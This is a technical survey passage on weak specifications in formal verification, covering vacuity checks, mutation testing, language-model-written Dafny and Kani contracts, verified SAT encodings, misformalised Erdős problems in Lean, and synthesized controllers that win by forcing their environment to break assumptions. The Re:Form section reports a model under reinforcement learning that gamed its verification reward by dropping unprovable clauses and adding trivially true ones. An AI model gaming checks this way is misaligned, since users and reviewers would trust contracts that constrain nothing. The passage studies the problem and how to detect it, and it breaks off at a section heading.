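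Kani also has a "cover" command, which checks whether any run can reach a certain line with a certain condition true. Kani's *Cover statement* explains that the tool translates this into two assertions, "false" and "not the condition", both of which are meant to fail. If Kani proves the first, no run reaches the line. If it proves only the second, runs reach the line but the condition is never true there. Unless the user sets an option, neither result makes the overall verification fail, so a user who looks only at the final verdict will miss them.

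An example from Kani (2023) needs the second assertion. A function should produce arrays in which the last element of every slice (a stretch of neighbouring elements) is at least as large as the sum of the elements before it. The harness checks an arbitrary slice. In Rust, the usual notation for a slice leaves out the element at the end position. The harness also required the end position to be less than the array's length, so no slice contained the array's last element. The array [5, 8, 20, 57, 70] passed, although 20 + 57 is more than 70.

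A cover check for a slice as long as the whole array revealed this mistake. "Assert false" would not have, because many slices were still possible and the proof would have failed as it should. The first repair included the element at the end position, but another cover check revealed that this made empty slices impossible. Restoring the original notation and letting the end position equal the array's length solves both problems.

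Kani's term for this mistake is overconstraining, because the harness excludes inputs that matter. But the fewer inputs a harness covers, the more functions pass, so the specification of the function being verified is underconstrained.

### Changing the program

Certora's *Checking Specifications* calls the "assert false" test useful but not a good measure of coverage, and refers readers to mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to the program and verifies the result, called a mutant, against the same specification. If a mutant survives (passes verification) but behaves differently from the original program, the specification does not restrict the behaviour that changed.

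Suppose a function should return the absolute value, y, of an integer x. It returns x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. Because an absolute value is never negative, the author writes the postcondition y ≥ 0. The verifier accepts the function, and the pass is not vacuous, since every input reaches the check. The table shows the results for four mutants under this postcondition, under the alternative "y is x or −x", and under both together.

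| Function body | y ≥ 0 | y is x or −x | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | passes | passes | passes |
| return 0 | passes | fails at x = 1 | fails |
| return x·x | passes | fails at x = 2 | fails |
| return x | fails at x = −1 | passes | fails |
| return −x | fails at x = 1 | passes | fails |

The author's postcondition lets the mutants "return 0" and "return x·x" survive. Adding "y is x or −x" removes both. The new condition would not be enough alone, because it does not constrain the sign of y. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one result for each input, so a mutant can survive only if it also computes the absolute value.

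One such mutant changes "x ≥ 0" to "x > 0". The function then returns −0 for x = 0, which is still 0, so the mutant survives even though the specification has no gap. A mutant can also fail verification for a reason unrelated to the postcondition. The table assumes whole numbers of any size, as in Dafny. With 32-bit integers, 46,341 squared is too large to store, so a verifier that checks for overflow would reject "return x·x" even though the postcondition y ≥ 0 is as weak as before.

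Some published contracts are just as weak. Delmas and colleagues verify a greatest-common-divisor function from the software that runs Amazon's Lambda service. Their first harness checks that the result is a common divisor. A mutant that always returns 1 would survive, because 1 divides everything. Their second version needs no limit on the number of loop steps, but its postcondition requires only that the result be positive. They chose this weaker postcondition because the solver Z3 could not prove the divisibility condition automatically. An author may therefore know that a specification is weak and keep it because the stronger one is too hard to prove.

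In model checking, the corresponding idea is coverage. Purandare and Somenzi explain that it reverses vacuity detection by altering the model instead of the property. The on-demand arbiter, which issues a grant only after a request, passes the request property non-vacuously, and so does a mutant that issues one extra, unrequested grant. The author can discover that "no grant without a request" is missing from the specification only by comparing the two arbiters. Purandare and Somenzi report no experimental figure for how often coverage finds such gaps.

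In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi give a reason to expect such gaps. The designer often writes the specification, and so has probably overlooked any behaviour missing from it.

The simplest measure Chockler and colleagues describe flips one output signal in one state and checks the property again on the resulting mutant. In one of their examples, the property is that every grant to user 1 is followed by a grant to user 2. If the mutant switches off the only grant to user 1, the property still holds, but only vacuously, because user 1 never receives a grant. The result wrongly suggests that the original grant played no role. Chockler and colleagues therefore also check whether a surviving mutant passes vacuously. This extra check is essential for mutants that only remove behaviour, because a property that holds on every run also holds on any subset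 of those runs, so all such mutants survive the simple test.

Mutation testing needs a new proof for every mutant. Tomb and Joshi get similar information from a single proof by attaching a label to each assumption, assertion and program statement. After showing that no violation is possible, the SMT solver returns a list of the labels used in the proof, and anything not on the list could change without breaking the proof. If an assertion is not on the list, the proof relied on a contradiction. A precondition not on the list is unnecessary, and a program statement not on the list is either unreachable or unconstrained.

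Their example is a binary search that requires a sorted list but has no postcondition, so Dafny proves only what it always checks, including that the program never reads outside the list. The analysis shows that this proof does not depend on the list being sorted or on what the return statements return. The solver may report more than the proof needs, so the method can overlook gaps.

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four bodies of Dafny code, including two Amazon cryptography libraries, and got 707 warnings. About three-quarters concerned unnecessary assumptions or assertions. The most serious problem was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny itself generates, which caused 69 warnings in one library and has since been fixed. Another 31 warnings were about deliberate proofs by contradiction. Dafny highlights unconstrained code rather than issuing a warning, so these counts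 don't show how often the specifications were too weak.

On one codebase, the analysis gave 78 warnings, while adding "assert false" throughout gave 2,897, too many to sort through. The analysis increased total verification time by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few difficult proofs. It also caused a few more proofs to fail.

### Specifications written by language models

Researchers now use language models to write contracts for existing programs. A verifier can reject a contract that the program violates, but a weak contract passes easily.

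Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters to write Dafny contracts. They measured strength with a subset check, which compares the model's contract with a reference contract for the same program. If the reference has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the model's contract has P′ and Q′, the verifier must prove

P → P′ and P → (Q′ → Q).

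The first formula ensures that the model's contract covers every input the reference covers. The second ensures that, on those inputs, the reference permits every result the model's contract permits. Suppose the reference for the absolute-value function has the complete postcondition and the model writes only y ≥ 0. For x = 2, the result 4 satisfies the model's postcondition but not the reference's, so the second proof fails.

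The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's results on 512 programs that were not in its training data. Every version was first trained on examples. Two versions then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

| Reward after learning from examples | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
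| none | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| for verification and for passing the subset check | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the share of verified contracts by 30 percentage points, but the share of strong contracts by only three. Yan and colleagues found that the model had learned to leave out clauses it could not prove and to add clauses that are always true, such as "500 ≤ 5000". With the additional reward, slightly fewer contracts passed the verifier, but many more of them were strong.

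Yan and colleagues also analysed 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model. They classed 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and four as trivial, three of which had "true" as the postcondition. Many of the weak contracts passed the verifier and failed only the subset check. The count of 60 is probably somewhat too high because it includes cases where Dafny could not parse the comparison. Trivial contracts were rare partly because this model had already been trained by reinforcement learning with the subset check.

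Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the reference contracts, so a contract that passes the check may be weaker than a person would want. A verified contract can also contain restrictions that aren't useful. Yan and colleagues present a function that returns 100 divided by x as a success, because the model made the hidden requirement "x is not zero" explicit. But the model also required x to divide 100 exactly. Integer division works for x = 3 too, so the contract excludes a valid use of the function. Tomb and Joshi's analysis could help because it looks for preconditions that a proof does not need.

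*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) generates Kani contracts for Rust functions that bypass some of the compiler's safety checks. Of 54 functions with a reference contract, 48 received a contract that passed verification, but only 31 received one at least as strong as the reference. The system also checks each verified contract for contradictory preconditions. It takes the safety requirements from the function's documentation, because a model given only the code tends to copy the code's mistakes into the contract.

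Most programs have no reference contract, so *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants instead. It generates variants of a C program that behave differently from the original and counts how many the specification rules out. It then shows the remaining variants to the language model, which tries to write a stronger specification. On 50 source files averaging 456 lines, over 90% of the output was correct, and average recall, measured against handwritten specifications, was over 75%. SpecSyn's specifications were strong enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 target properties in open-source programs, compared with 883 for OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

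The mutant count in this method can overstate the specification's strength. The system treats a mutant as ruled out whenever the verifier fails to prove some part of the specification for it. The verifier can fail either because the mutant violates the specification or because the proof is too difficult.

*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) combines the methods differently for hardware. It has a language model write security properties for chips, discards those that look vacuous, and has the model write more whenever coverage is below a threshold. The paper reports average coverage of about 88% and five bugs found in a faulty chip design from a hacking competition. The coverage figures draw on several measures. One counts all the logic that could influence a property, which is a looser standard than counting only the logic where a change would make the property fail.

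Testing a specification against mutants measures how closely it fits the program, which may not do what its author intended. If both branches of the absolute-value function return x by mistake, the postcondition "y = x" rules out every mutant that behaves differently, even though it describes the bug exactly. Yan and colleagues gave one of their models this faulty program, and it wrote the correct postcondition, "y ≥ 0, and y is x or −x", which Dafny then could not prove. The specification was useful because it reflected what the function was meant to do.

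### Proving that a formula matches the problem

Mathematicians who use SAT solvers also need to establish that the formula expresses the intended problem, because a certificate of unsatisfiability proves only that the formula has no solution. Building two separate encoders, as Gippini Requeijo did, makes an encoding error less likely. A verified encoding gives stronger assurance because it includes a machine-checked proof that the solver's result for the formula settles the original problem.

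Such a proof matters when the solver reports "unsatisfiable", because there is then no answer to check against the original problem. The proof must show that any solution to the original problem would have satisfied the formula.

An underconstrained encoding can meet this condition. The faulty exam timetable encoding still admitted every good solution, so if further requirements had made it unsatisfiable, the school could have concluded that no good timetable existed. Impossibility results can be wrong when constraints are too strict, including constraints that an author adds "without loss of generality" to save time.

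A large example is the empty hexagon problem, which is to find the smallest number of points in the plane, with no three on a line, that guarantees six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Overmars found an arrangement of 29 points without such a hexagon in 2003. In 2024 Heule and Scheucher used a SAT solver and about 17,300 hours of processor time to show that 30 points always contain one.

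Because a formula cannot list all possible positions of 30 points, the encoding uses a variable for each of the 4,060 ways to choose three points. Each variable records whether the path through its three points turns left or right. Some constraints state rules that these turns obey in every real arrangement, and others forbid an empty hexagon. Some combinations of turns obey the rules even though no real arrangement produces them, but they are harmless because the formula was unsatisfiable even with them included.

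*Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and others, 2024) then verified the encoding in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. It proves that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give a satisfying assignment, and it justifies simplifications such as numbering the points from left to right. Certificates checked outside Lean show the remaining step, that no satisfying assignment exists. A sceptical reader no longer has to study the program that generated the formula, but still has to read the final theorem and the definitions of terms such as "convex" and "empty".

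### Correct proofs of a different statement

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but it may not be the statement people wanted to prove. This problem has become more pressing with AI systems that work directly from formal statements.

In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, a Lean version of problem 124 from a website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. It concerns distinct whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(dᵢ − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the dᵢ, using each power of each dᵢ at most once. Aristotle proved that it is, and Lean accepted the proof.

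The formal statement differed from the intended problem in two ways. First, the Lean text mistakenly required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, while the comment beside it had "at least 1". Alexeev corrected this, and Aristotle proved the corrected version as well.

The other, more important difference was that the Lean statement counted 1 as a power of every base, since any number to the power of zero is 1. In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed a harder version that excludes 1 by starting from a higher power. That version also requires the bases to have no common factor, because if they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even.

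When 1 counts as a power of each base, the proof takes only a few lines. For any power x of one of the bases, the powers of each base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1. Suppose the powers are used in increasing order, and those used so far have total T and can make every number from 0 to T. The next power x is then at most T + 1, so including it makes every number up to T + x possible. The powers therefore make every positive whole number, not just the large ones.

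Without the ones, the same calculation for 3, 4 and 7 guarantees a total of only x − 4, not x − 1. The next power may then be too large, so the argument fails. Aristotle's proof is correct, but it does not settle the 1996 version.

The wrong sign was an encoding error. Allowing ones was the result of an incomplete requirement, since the website's wording also allowed them, apparently following later papers by Erdős. Comparing the Lean text with the website would have exposed only the wrong sign. Somebody had to go back to the 1996 paper to find that it treated ones differently.

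Problem 728 from the same website needed a similar correction. It asks for infinitely many triples a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. If nothing limits the size of a, choosing a = n makes both products n!·b!, and the problem is trivial. The theorem that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved in January 2026 excludes this choice by requiring both a and b to be below a fixed fraction of n.

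People now review formal statements much as they review code. The Lean version of problem 124 came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection started by Google DeepMind, where contributors propose statements and others compare them with the sources. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so a reviewer can rule out a hidden assumption. Reviewers can test the meaning by looking for trivial examples, trying to prove the opposite, or working out small cases by hand. For problem 124, checking the number 5 would have been enough, because with the bases 3, 4 and 7, the Lean statement allows 5 = 4 + 1, but no sum of powers equals 5 if 1 is excluded.

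## Synthesizing a controller that does not win by breaking its assumptions

A controller's specification, which consists of assumptions and guarantees, can also be easier to satisfy than its author realises. If the controller's actions affect whether an assumption holds, the controller can satisfy the specification by making that assumption fail.

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that keeps responding to inputs from its environment. The tool treats the task as a game between two players. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, such as requests or sensor readings, and the controller then chooses the outputs. This goes on for ever and produces an infinite run. The controller wins the run if the run satisfies the formula

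assumptions → guarantees.

The tool searches for a strategy that wins no matter which inputs the environment chooses. If such a strategy exists, the specification is realizable, and the tool returns the strategy as a finite state machine. Otherwise, it reports "unrealizable".

Because the formula is an implication, the controller also wins every run on which an assumption fails. This is another case of antecedent failure, with worse consequences than in model checking. A model checker examines one fixed system, and if a property's condition never arises there, the cause is usually an accident of the design or the model. A synthesis tool searches all possible controllers. If one of them can make an assumption fail on every run, it belongs to S, the set of answers that satisfy the specification, and the specification does not rank any other controller above it.

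Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises a team's owners that the team will win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### A controller that never grants

Their first formal example is the specification

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g),

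where r is a request from the environment and g is a grant from the controller.

| Part | Role | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GF r | assumption | there is always another request to come |
| G(r → X(¬r W g)) | assumption | after a request, the environment makes no further request until there is a grant |
| G(r → X g) | guarantee | a grant follows every request at the next step |

The intended controller grants each request one step later and is easy to build, but a controller that never grants anything also satisfies the formula.

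Suppose the environment makes its first request at step 5. The guarantee requires a grant at step 6, but none comes, so the guarantee fails. If the environment makes another request, say at step 9, it breaks the assumption about waiting for a grant. If it never makes another request, it breaks the assumption of endless requests, as does an environment that never makes a request at all. Every run therefore breaks an assumption, so the controller wins every run.

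Both assumptions are reasonable, and an environment facing the intended controller can easily satisfy both. They conflict only if the controller stops issuing grants.

The controller that never grants would win under any guarantee, even an impossible one. An author who had asked for something impossible would therefore not get the "unrealizable" result that would have revealed the mistake.

### Preferences that the implication leaves out

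Bloem and colleagues write the standard reading as a table of payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. They contrast it with the payoffs for two other lines of research, on controllers that tolerate errors and controllers that cooperate with their environment.

| Outcome of the run | Standard | Error-tolerant | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
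| assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The controller that never issues a grant scores as well as the intended one under the standard payoffs, but it gets the lowest score in the column under the cooperative payoffs. The cooperative payoffs even rank a run where the environment behaves as assumed and only the controller fails above a run where both fail.

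Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized system. "Be Correct!" means meeting the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions, and it is the only goal the implication ensures. "Don't be Lazy!" means meeting the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. "Never Give Up!" means a controller that can't succeed against every environment should still succeed when it can. "Cooperate!" means allowing or helping the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

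They illustrate laziness with a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If more arrive, the system may stop serving all planes and still satisfy its specification, even though serving them a little more slowly would be far better. The system might also cope with many more than 100 planes as long as they don't all signal an emergency together. A tool that considers only the worst case would treat the situation as lost and choose the outputs arbitrarily. They want to avoid controllers that give up in this way.

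In these aviation examples, the environment breaks the assumption on its own, and the controller then responds badly. By contrast, the controller that never grants causes the assumption to fail, so it violates the goal of cooperation.

### What the stricter reading excludes

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation needed for synthesis from specifications in full linear temporal logic, the language of the formulas above, can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a class of specifications called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, for which the growth is singly exponential.

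A GR(1) specification divides both the assumptions and the guarantees into conditions on the initial state, safety conditions and liveness conditions. A safety condition requires that something never happens, so any violation occurs at a specific step of the run. A liveness condition requires that something happens infinitely often. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the event may still occur later.

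GR(1) tools also use a stricter form of the implication. The controller must satisfy its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions, even if a liveness assumption fails later.

Under this rule, the controller that never grants loses. It violates the safety guarantee "a grant follows every request at the next step" at step 6, before the environment has broken any safety assumption. The assumption of endless requests is a liveness condition, so its failure no longer excuses this violation.

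Example 3 from Bloem and colleagues changes only the guarantee, from G(r → X g) to G(r → F g), so that a grant must eventually follow each request. The guarantee can no longer definitely fail at any particular step. The environment still has to repeat its request too early or stay silent forever, and either breaks an assumption. The controller that never grants therefore wins again, even under the strict reading.

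The strict reading thus protects safety guarantees but not liveness guarantees. This gap is serious because liveness guarantees often express the controller's purpose, such as answering requests or reaching a destination, and a controller that does nothing rarely violates a safety condition.

### A robot that parks in the way

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a widely used tool making this mistake. In its example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The tool has to synthesize a controller for one robot, and the other, called the obstacle, is part of the environment.

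| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | goal of the robot | passage | goal of the obstacle |
| Lower row | goal and start of the obstacle | passage | goal and start of the robot |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. In each round, the obstacle moves first, by at most one cell, and the robot sees this move before making its own. Neither can enter an occupied cell. The robot must visit both of its goal cells infinitely often.

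No controller could guarantee this if the obstacle could stay in the middle column forever. Majumdar and colleagues therefore assume that the obstacle also visits both of its goal cells infinitely often, so it has to keep crossing the passage and will always clear it again.

In the intended strategy, the robot waits in its corner until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, and then enters the lower middle cell. Once the obstacle has reached its upper right goal, the robot moves up through the passage and turns left to its goal. The two return by repeating the manoeuvre in the other direction.

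Slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, returned a different strategy. If the obstacle does not start moving immediately, the robot drives into the passage and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never reach the upper row. If the obstacle does move up first, the robot drives to the lower left cell and parks on the obstacle's goal. In both cases the robot stops visiting its own goals but still wins, because the obstacle can no longer visit both of its goals and the assumption fails. The strict reading doesn't rule out this strategy, since the robot's visits are liveness guarantees and the rules of movement are the only safety conditions.

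### Keeping the assumptions achievable

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call non-conflictingness. Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still be able to fulfil its liveness assumptions.

Let R be the set of infinite runs that can occur under the controller, and let A be the set of runs that satisfy the liveness assumptions. For any set of runs, pfx gives the set of their finite beginnings. A controller is non-conflicting if

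pfx(R) = pfx(R ∩ A).

In other words, however a run under the controller begins, it can still continue under that controller in a way that satisfies the assumptions. The parked robot fails this test because once it stands on the obstacle's goal for good, the obstacle can never get there. As usual, every run in R ∩ A must also satisfy the guarantees.

Adding another temporal formula to the guarantees can't achieve the same effect. Such a formula describes single runs, so if it holds for every run of one controller, it also holds for any controller whose runs are a subset of those. Non-conflictingness does not carry over in this way. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, a controller allows play to circle through three states forever, but it is non-conflicting because the environment can always reach the state named in its assumption. A controller that allows only the circling run is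 conflicting, even though the first controller also allows that run.

A run that violates the environment's assumption looks the same whether the environment could have satisfied the assumption or not. Telling these cases apart requires a condition on the other runs that were possible. For a single assumption that a state a occurs infinitely often, the condition is AG EF a, which means that from every state that play can reach, some continuation leads to a.

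Since no extra guarantee can express the requirement, Majumdar and colleagues changed the synthesis algorithm. The standard algorithm computes the set of winning states by adjusting sets of states repeatedly until they stop changing, with three such calculations nested inside each other. With one assumption and one goal, a state counts as winning if the controller can do any of the following:

- visit its goal there and continue from another winning state
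- force play closer to its goal
- force play to stay among states that do not fulfil the assumption

The robot legitimately needs the last option so that it can wait while the obstacle is still on its way, but the algorithm does not distinguish waiting from blocking. It ranks the winning states by progress and builds the strategy from the ranks. In a ten-state example, a state from which the goal is reachable gets the same rank as one from which it is not, so no strategy built from the ranks can systematically avoid the dead end.

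The new algorithm nests a fourth calculation inside the others. It accepts waiting only in a state where at least one move, by either player, leads closer to the controller's goal. If that move is the controller's, the controller has to make it. So the robot can wait for the obstacle to leave the passage, but it can't park there.

This keeps the controller's goals achievable, but not necessarily the environment's. For example, a robot might visit its own corners forever while keeping the obstacle out of one of the other corners. The method checks for this by deleting the states that fulfil an assumption and testing whether the controller could still meet its goals. If it could, the method adds that assumption to the controller's goals.

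### What the stricter search costs

Majumdar and colleagues built the new algorithm into slugs and ran both it and the standard algorithm on larger mazes. In all five mazes below, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocks the obstacle.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states | Standard: time | Non-conflicting: states | Non-conflicting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
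| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

The size comparison is unfair because a robot that parks needs far fewer states than one that travels back and forth. For a fairer test, Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells per round and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm then took 37 seconds and produced 3,926 states, while the new one took 163 seconds and produced 6,000. The relative gap in time was wider in the 63 × 2 maze, where the standard algorithm took 2 seconds and the new one took 54.

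In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps grows with the square of the number of states in the game for both algorithms, where each step handles a whole set of states at once. In practice, the new algorithm took between about four and a few dozen times as long as the other wherever the times were long enough to compare. All of these figures come from variations on one maze, which its designers chose to show the problem. The only other tests used three specifications without liveness conditions, and on these both algorithms returned the same strategies in almost the same time.

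The condition is also limited because it requires only that the obstacle can still reach its goals by some route, which the obstacle may be unable to take. Suppose the obstacle in the maze has to return to the lower left cell to recharge before going on to the upper right, while the robot is standing in the lower middle cell. Under the synthesized strategy, the robot blocks the way back and the obstacle is stuck. Majumdar and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that the environment is "maximally flexible".

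### Finding the flaw before synthesis

An author can also check, before running the synthesis, whether a controller could force the environment to violate the assumptions. Klein and Pnueli introduced this idea in 2010 and called a description of the environment well-separated if the controller cannot do this.

The test resembles adding "assert false" to a program. The tool removes the controller's safety guarantees and initial conditions, and replaces its liveness guarantees with one that is impossible to satisfy. The controller can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can still win from some reachable state, the specification is not well-separated. Conner and colleagues' software also reports whether the controller can force the violation from the beginning or only from a later state, and which kind of assumption fails.

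In the example with requests and grants, the controller that never grants passes this test, so the specification is not well-separated. The test does not depend on the guarantees, so the result is the same for both versions of the guarantee. Yet under GR(1) rules, only the version with eventual grants admits the unwanted controller. Finding that a specification is not well-separated therefore warns of a weakness in its assumptions. The guarantees determine whether a controller can exploit that weakness, and the algorithm determines whether the tool returns such a controller.

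Engineers ran into this problem before they had an automatic test for it. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a toy forklift that sometimes stopped and never moved again. The specification assumed that the reading of the forklift's station sensor does not change while the forklift stands still. This is true of the real machine, but if another assumption says, for instance, that the reading will keep changing, a controller can make the two assumptions contradict each other by stopping.

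To find the cause, the team had their tool label every transition of the controller with one of three reasons for including it. The labels showed that the controller was forcing a violation of the assumptions. The case study concludes that it would have helped to search for such cases automatically and let the engineer decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

The tools for Spectra, a language for writing controller specifications, now include such a search. According to *Spectra* (2019), an engineer can ask for a strategy that shows how the controller forces the violation. The tools can also compute a core, a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the problem, and highlight it in the text. For the requests and grants, the core would contain both assumptions, because the controller can't force either one to fail without the other. The environment could keep sending requests if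 there were no rule about waiting, and it could stop after one if there were no assumption of endless requests.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, analyzed 79 specifications in this way and concluded that the flaw is common. Their result is about specifications that permit a forced violation. The number of controllers that relied on one could be lower, for the reason just given. Majumdar and colleagues say that tools such as slugs regularly produce assumption-breaking controllers, but their experiments cover only the maze.

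The test is more likely to become routine if it is fast. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, propose shortcuts for detecting the flaw quickly and report that they are effective on benchmarks from the literature. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking* (2025) adds more shortcuts as part of a general effort to make GR(1) tools faster.

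### Auditing the finished controller

Conner and colleagues examine the controller as well as the specification. Their software generates robot controllers from a list of capabilities, such as moving, grasping an item or flying a trajectory, each of which reports success or failure. They compare several ways of writing the specification on six models based on a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter.

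Liveness conditions again caused problems. A robot can't guarantee a delivery if every grasp fails, so the specification needs a condition about retries. One formulation assumes that outcomes are fair and has the controller store in memory that an action still has to be completed. With this formulation, slugs could return controllers that satisfied the specification but entered a cycle from which they could never reach the goal. Of the formulations tested, only one gave executable controllers for all six models under both encodings. It omitted this memory and stated the liveness condition differently.

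The software therefore searches the finished state machine for states from which the goal is unreachable. If it confirms one, it does not turn the strategy into a working controller. The well-separation test produces a diagnosis but does not stop the process.

An audit like this would catch the robot that parks, because that robot never visits its goals again. But the audit checks only the goals of the system being built, so it would miss a robot that reaches all its goals while preventing the obstacle from reaching one of the obstacle's goals. Conner and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish non-conflictingness.

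### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to delete an assumption that the controller doesn't need. In the version with eventual grants, a controller that grants at every step meets the guarantee in any environment, so the author can drop the assumption of endless requests. A controller that never grants then loses, because the environment can make one request and wait, which satisfies the remaining assumption but leaves the guarantee unmet.

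Deleting the assumption does not work in the maze, where no controller can succeed unless the obstacle keeps moving. Bloem and colleagues expect this to be usual, because specification writers tend to add assumptions only when synthesis fails without them. The same applies to assumptions that automatic repair tools propose, so those assumptions also need the well-separation test.

Where an assumption is necessary, the author can try to rewrite it so that the environment can fulfil it whatever the controller does. Bloem and colleagues discuss a 2013 paper by D'Ippolito and others that recommends this as a guideline. The author can check it by swapping the roles and using the tool to try to synthesize an environment that meets the assumptions against every possible controller. If this succeeds, no controller can stop the environment from meeting them. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition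 rather strong. In the maze, for example, two robots in a narrow passage can block each other, so an accurate description of the obstacle will fail the check. The obstacle that jumps over the robot would do better, but it would not accurately describe most real robots.

Another approach is to require that the assumptions and the guarantees both hold. Taken literally, this makes the controller responsible for everything the environment does, and most specifications become unrealizable. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, requires both where possible and weaker conditions otherwise, so that the system is always as cooperative as it can be. One of its examples is a system that helps to stabilise an aircraft and relies on an assumption about the pilot. If the specification requires only that the assumptions imply the guarantees, the system may add forces that make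 the pilot violate the assumption.

A controller can also rely too much on cooperation. If a tool synthesizes the controller and the environment together, the controller might work only with that environment. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a process that must copy another process's signal one step later. If the other process signals every third step, a copier that simply signals every third step, one step later, is correct until the other process changes. Assume-guarantee synthesis avoids this by requiring each process to work with any partner that meets its own specification, so the copier has to read the signal and repeat it.

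This requirement can rule out every solution. Suppose the copier must also never stay silent for two steps in a row. It can do that if its partner signals every second step, but the partner's specification also allows longer gaps, so no copier works with every permitted partner.

Non-conflicting synthesis requires less than any of these joint designs. The specification writer describes what the environment will achieve and does not have to know how. The controller must leave the environment some way to achieve it, and must meet its own guarantees if the environment does. This suits the maze well. The "kind" controllers of Gorenstein and colleagues have a similar aim, and never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would let them.

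Neither method can produce a controller if every winning controller has to block the environment. For example, if the robot also had to guard the passage permanently, the obstacle could never cross, and the specification's author would have to drop either the guard duty or the assumption. Getting no controller is useful because it reveals this conflict, which the standard algorithm would have hidden by returning a controller anyway.

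Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, question the usual practice of stating an assumption as a set of runs, since a controller may be able to steer play out of that set. They prefer to treat an assumption as a non-empty set of strategies for the environment. An environment that follows one of these strategies conforms to the assumption whatever the controller does, so the controller cannot force a violation. This approach is close to the guideline about swapping roles, and anyone specifying the maze example would have to describe the obstacle with the same care.

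The well-separation test is a sensible first step for an author with a GR(1) specification, since it needs no new modelling. If it finds a core, the author can look for an assumption to delete or correct. Non-conflicting or kind synthesis is worth the extra effort when the assumptions are accurate and the controller could break them, as in the maze.

### When the environment is an opponent

Sometimes a specification's author wants the program to break an assumption. For example, a specification for a chess program might assume that the opponent always makes another legal move. Checkmate makes this assumption false. A non-conflicting program would always have to leave the opponent a legal move, so it could never win. Bloem and colleagues also accept that forcing a violation may be intended if the environment is purely adversarial.

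They argue that this is the wrong picture for most engineering. In a large system, one component's assumptions usually summarise what the other components are supposed to do. A component can satisfy its own specification by forcing the others to violate theirs, but this breaks the system as a whole. The same holds for a human operator such as the pilot.

Even with a friendly environment, the tool should plan for the worst case wherever the assumptions leave details open. The obstacle in the maze may take any finite time to cross and may do so at the worst moment, but the robot must still reach its goals. Some methods replace the adversary with an environment that moves at random according to known probabilities, but an obstacle with its own goals does not move at random. Bloem and colleagues warn that a strategy that is optimal against a random environment can lose against an adversarial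 one.

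## Synthesizing or repairing a program without getting a degenerate one

Unlike controllers, which run forever, most programs take an input, return a result and stop. Tools can generate such programs too, usually from a postcondition on the result. If the postcondition is weak, a tool can return a degenerate program, one that meets the specification but does little or none of the intended work.

### The counterexample loop

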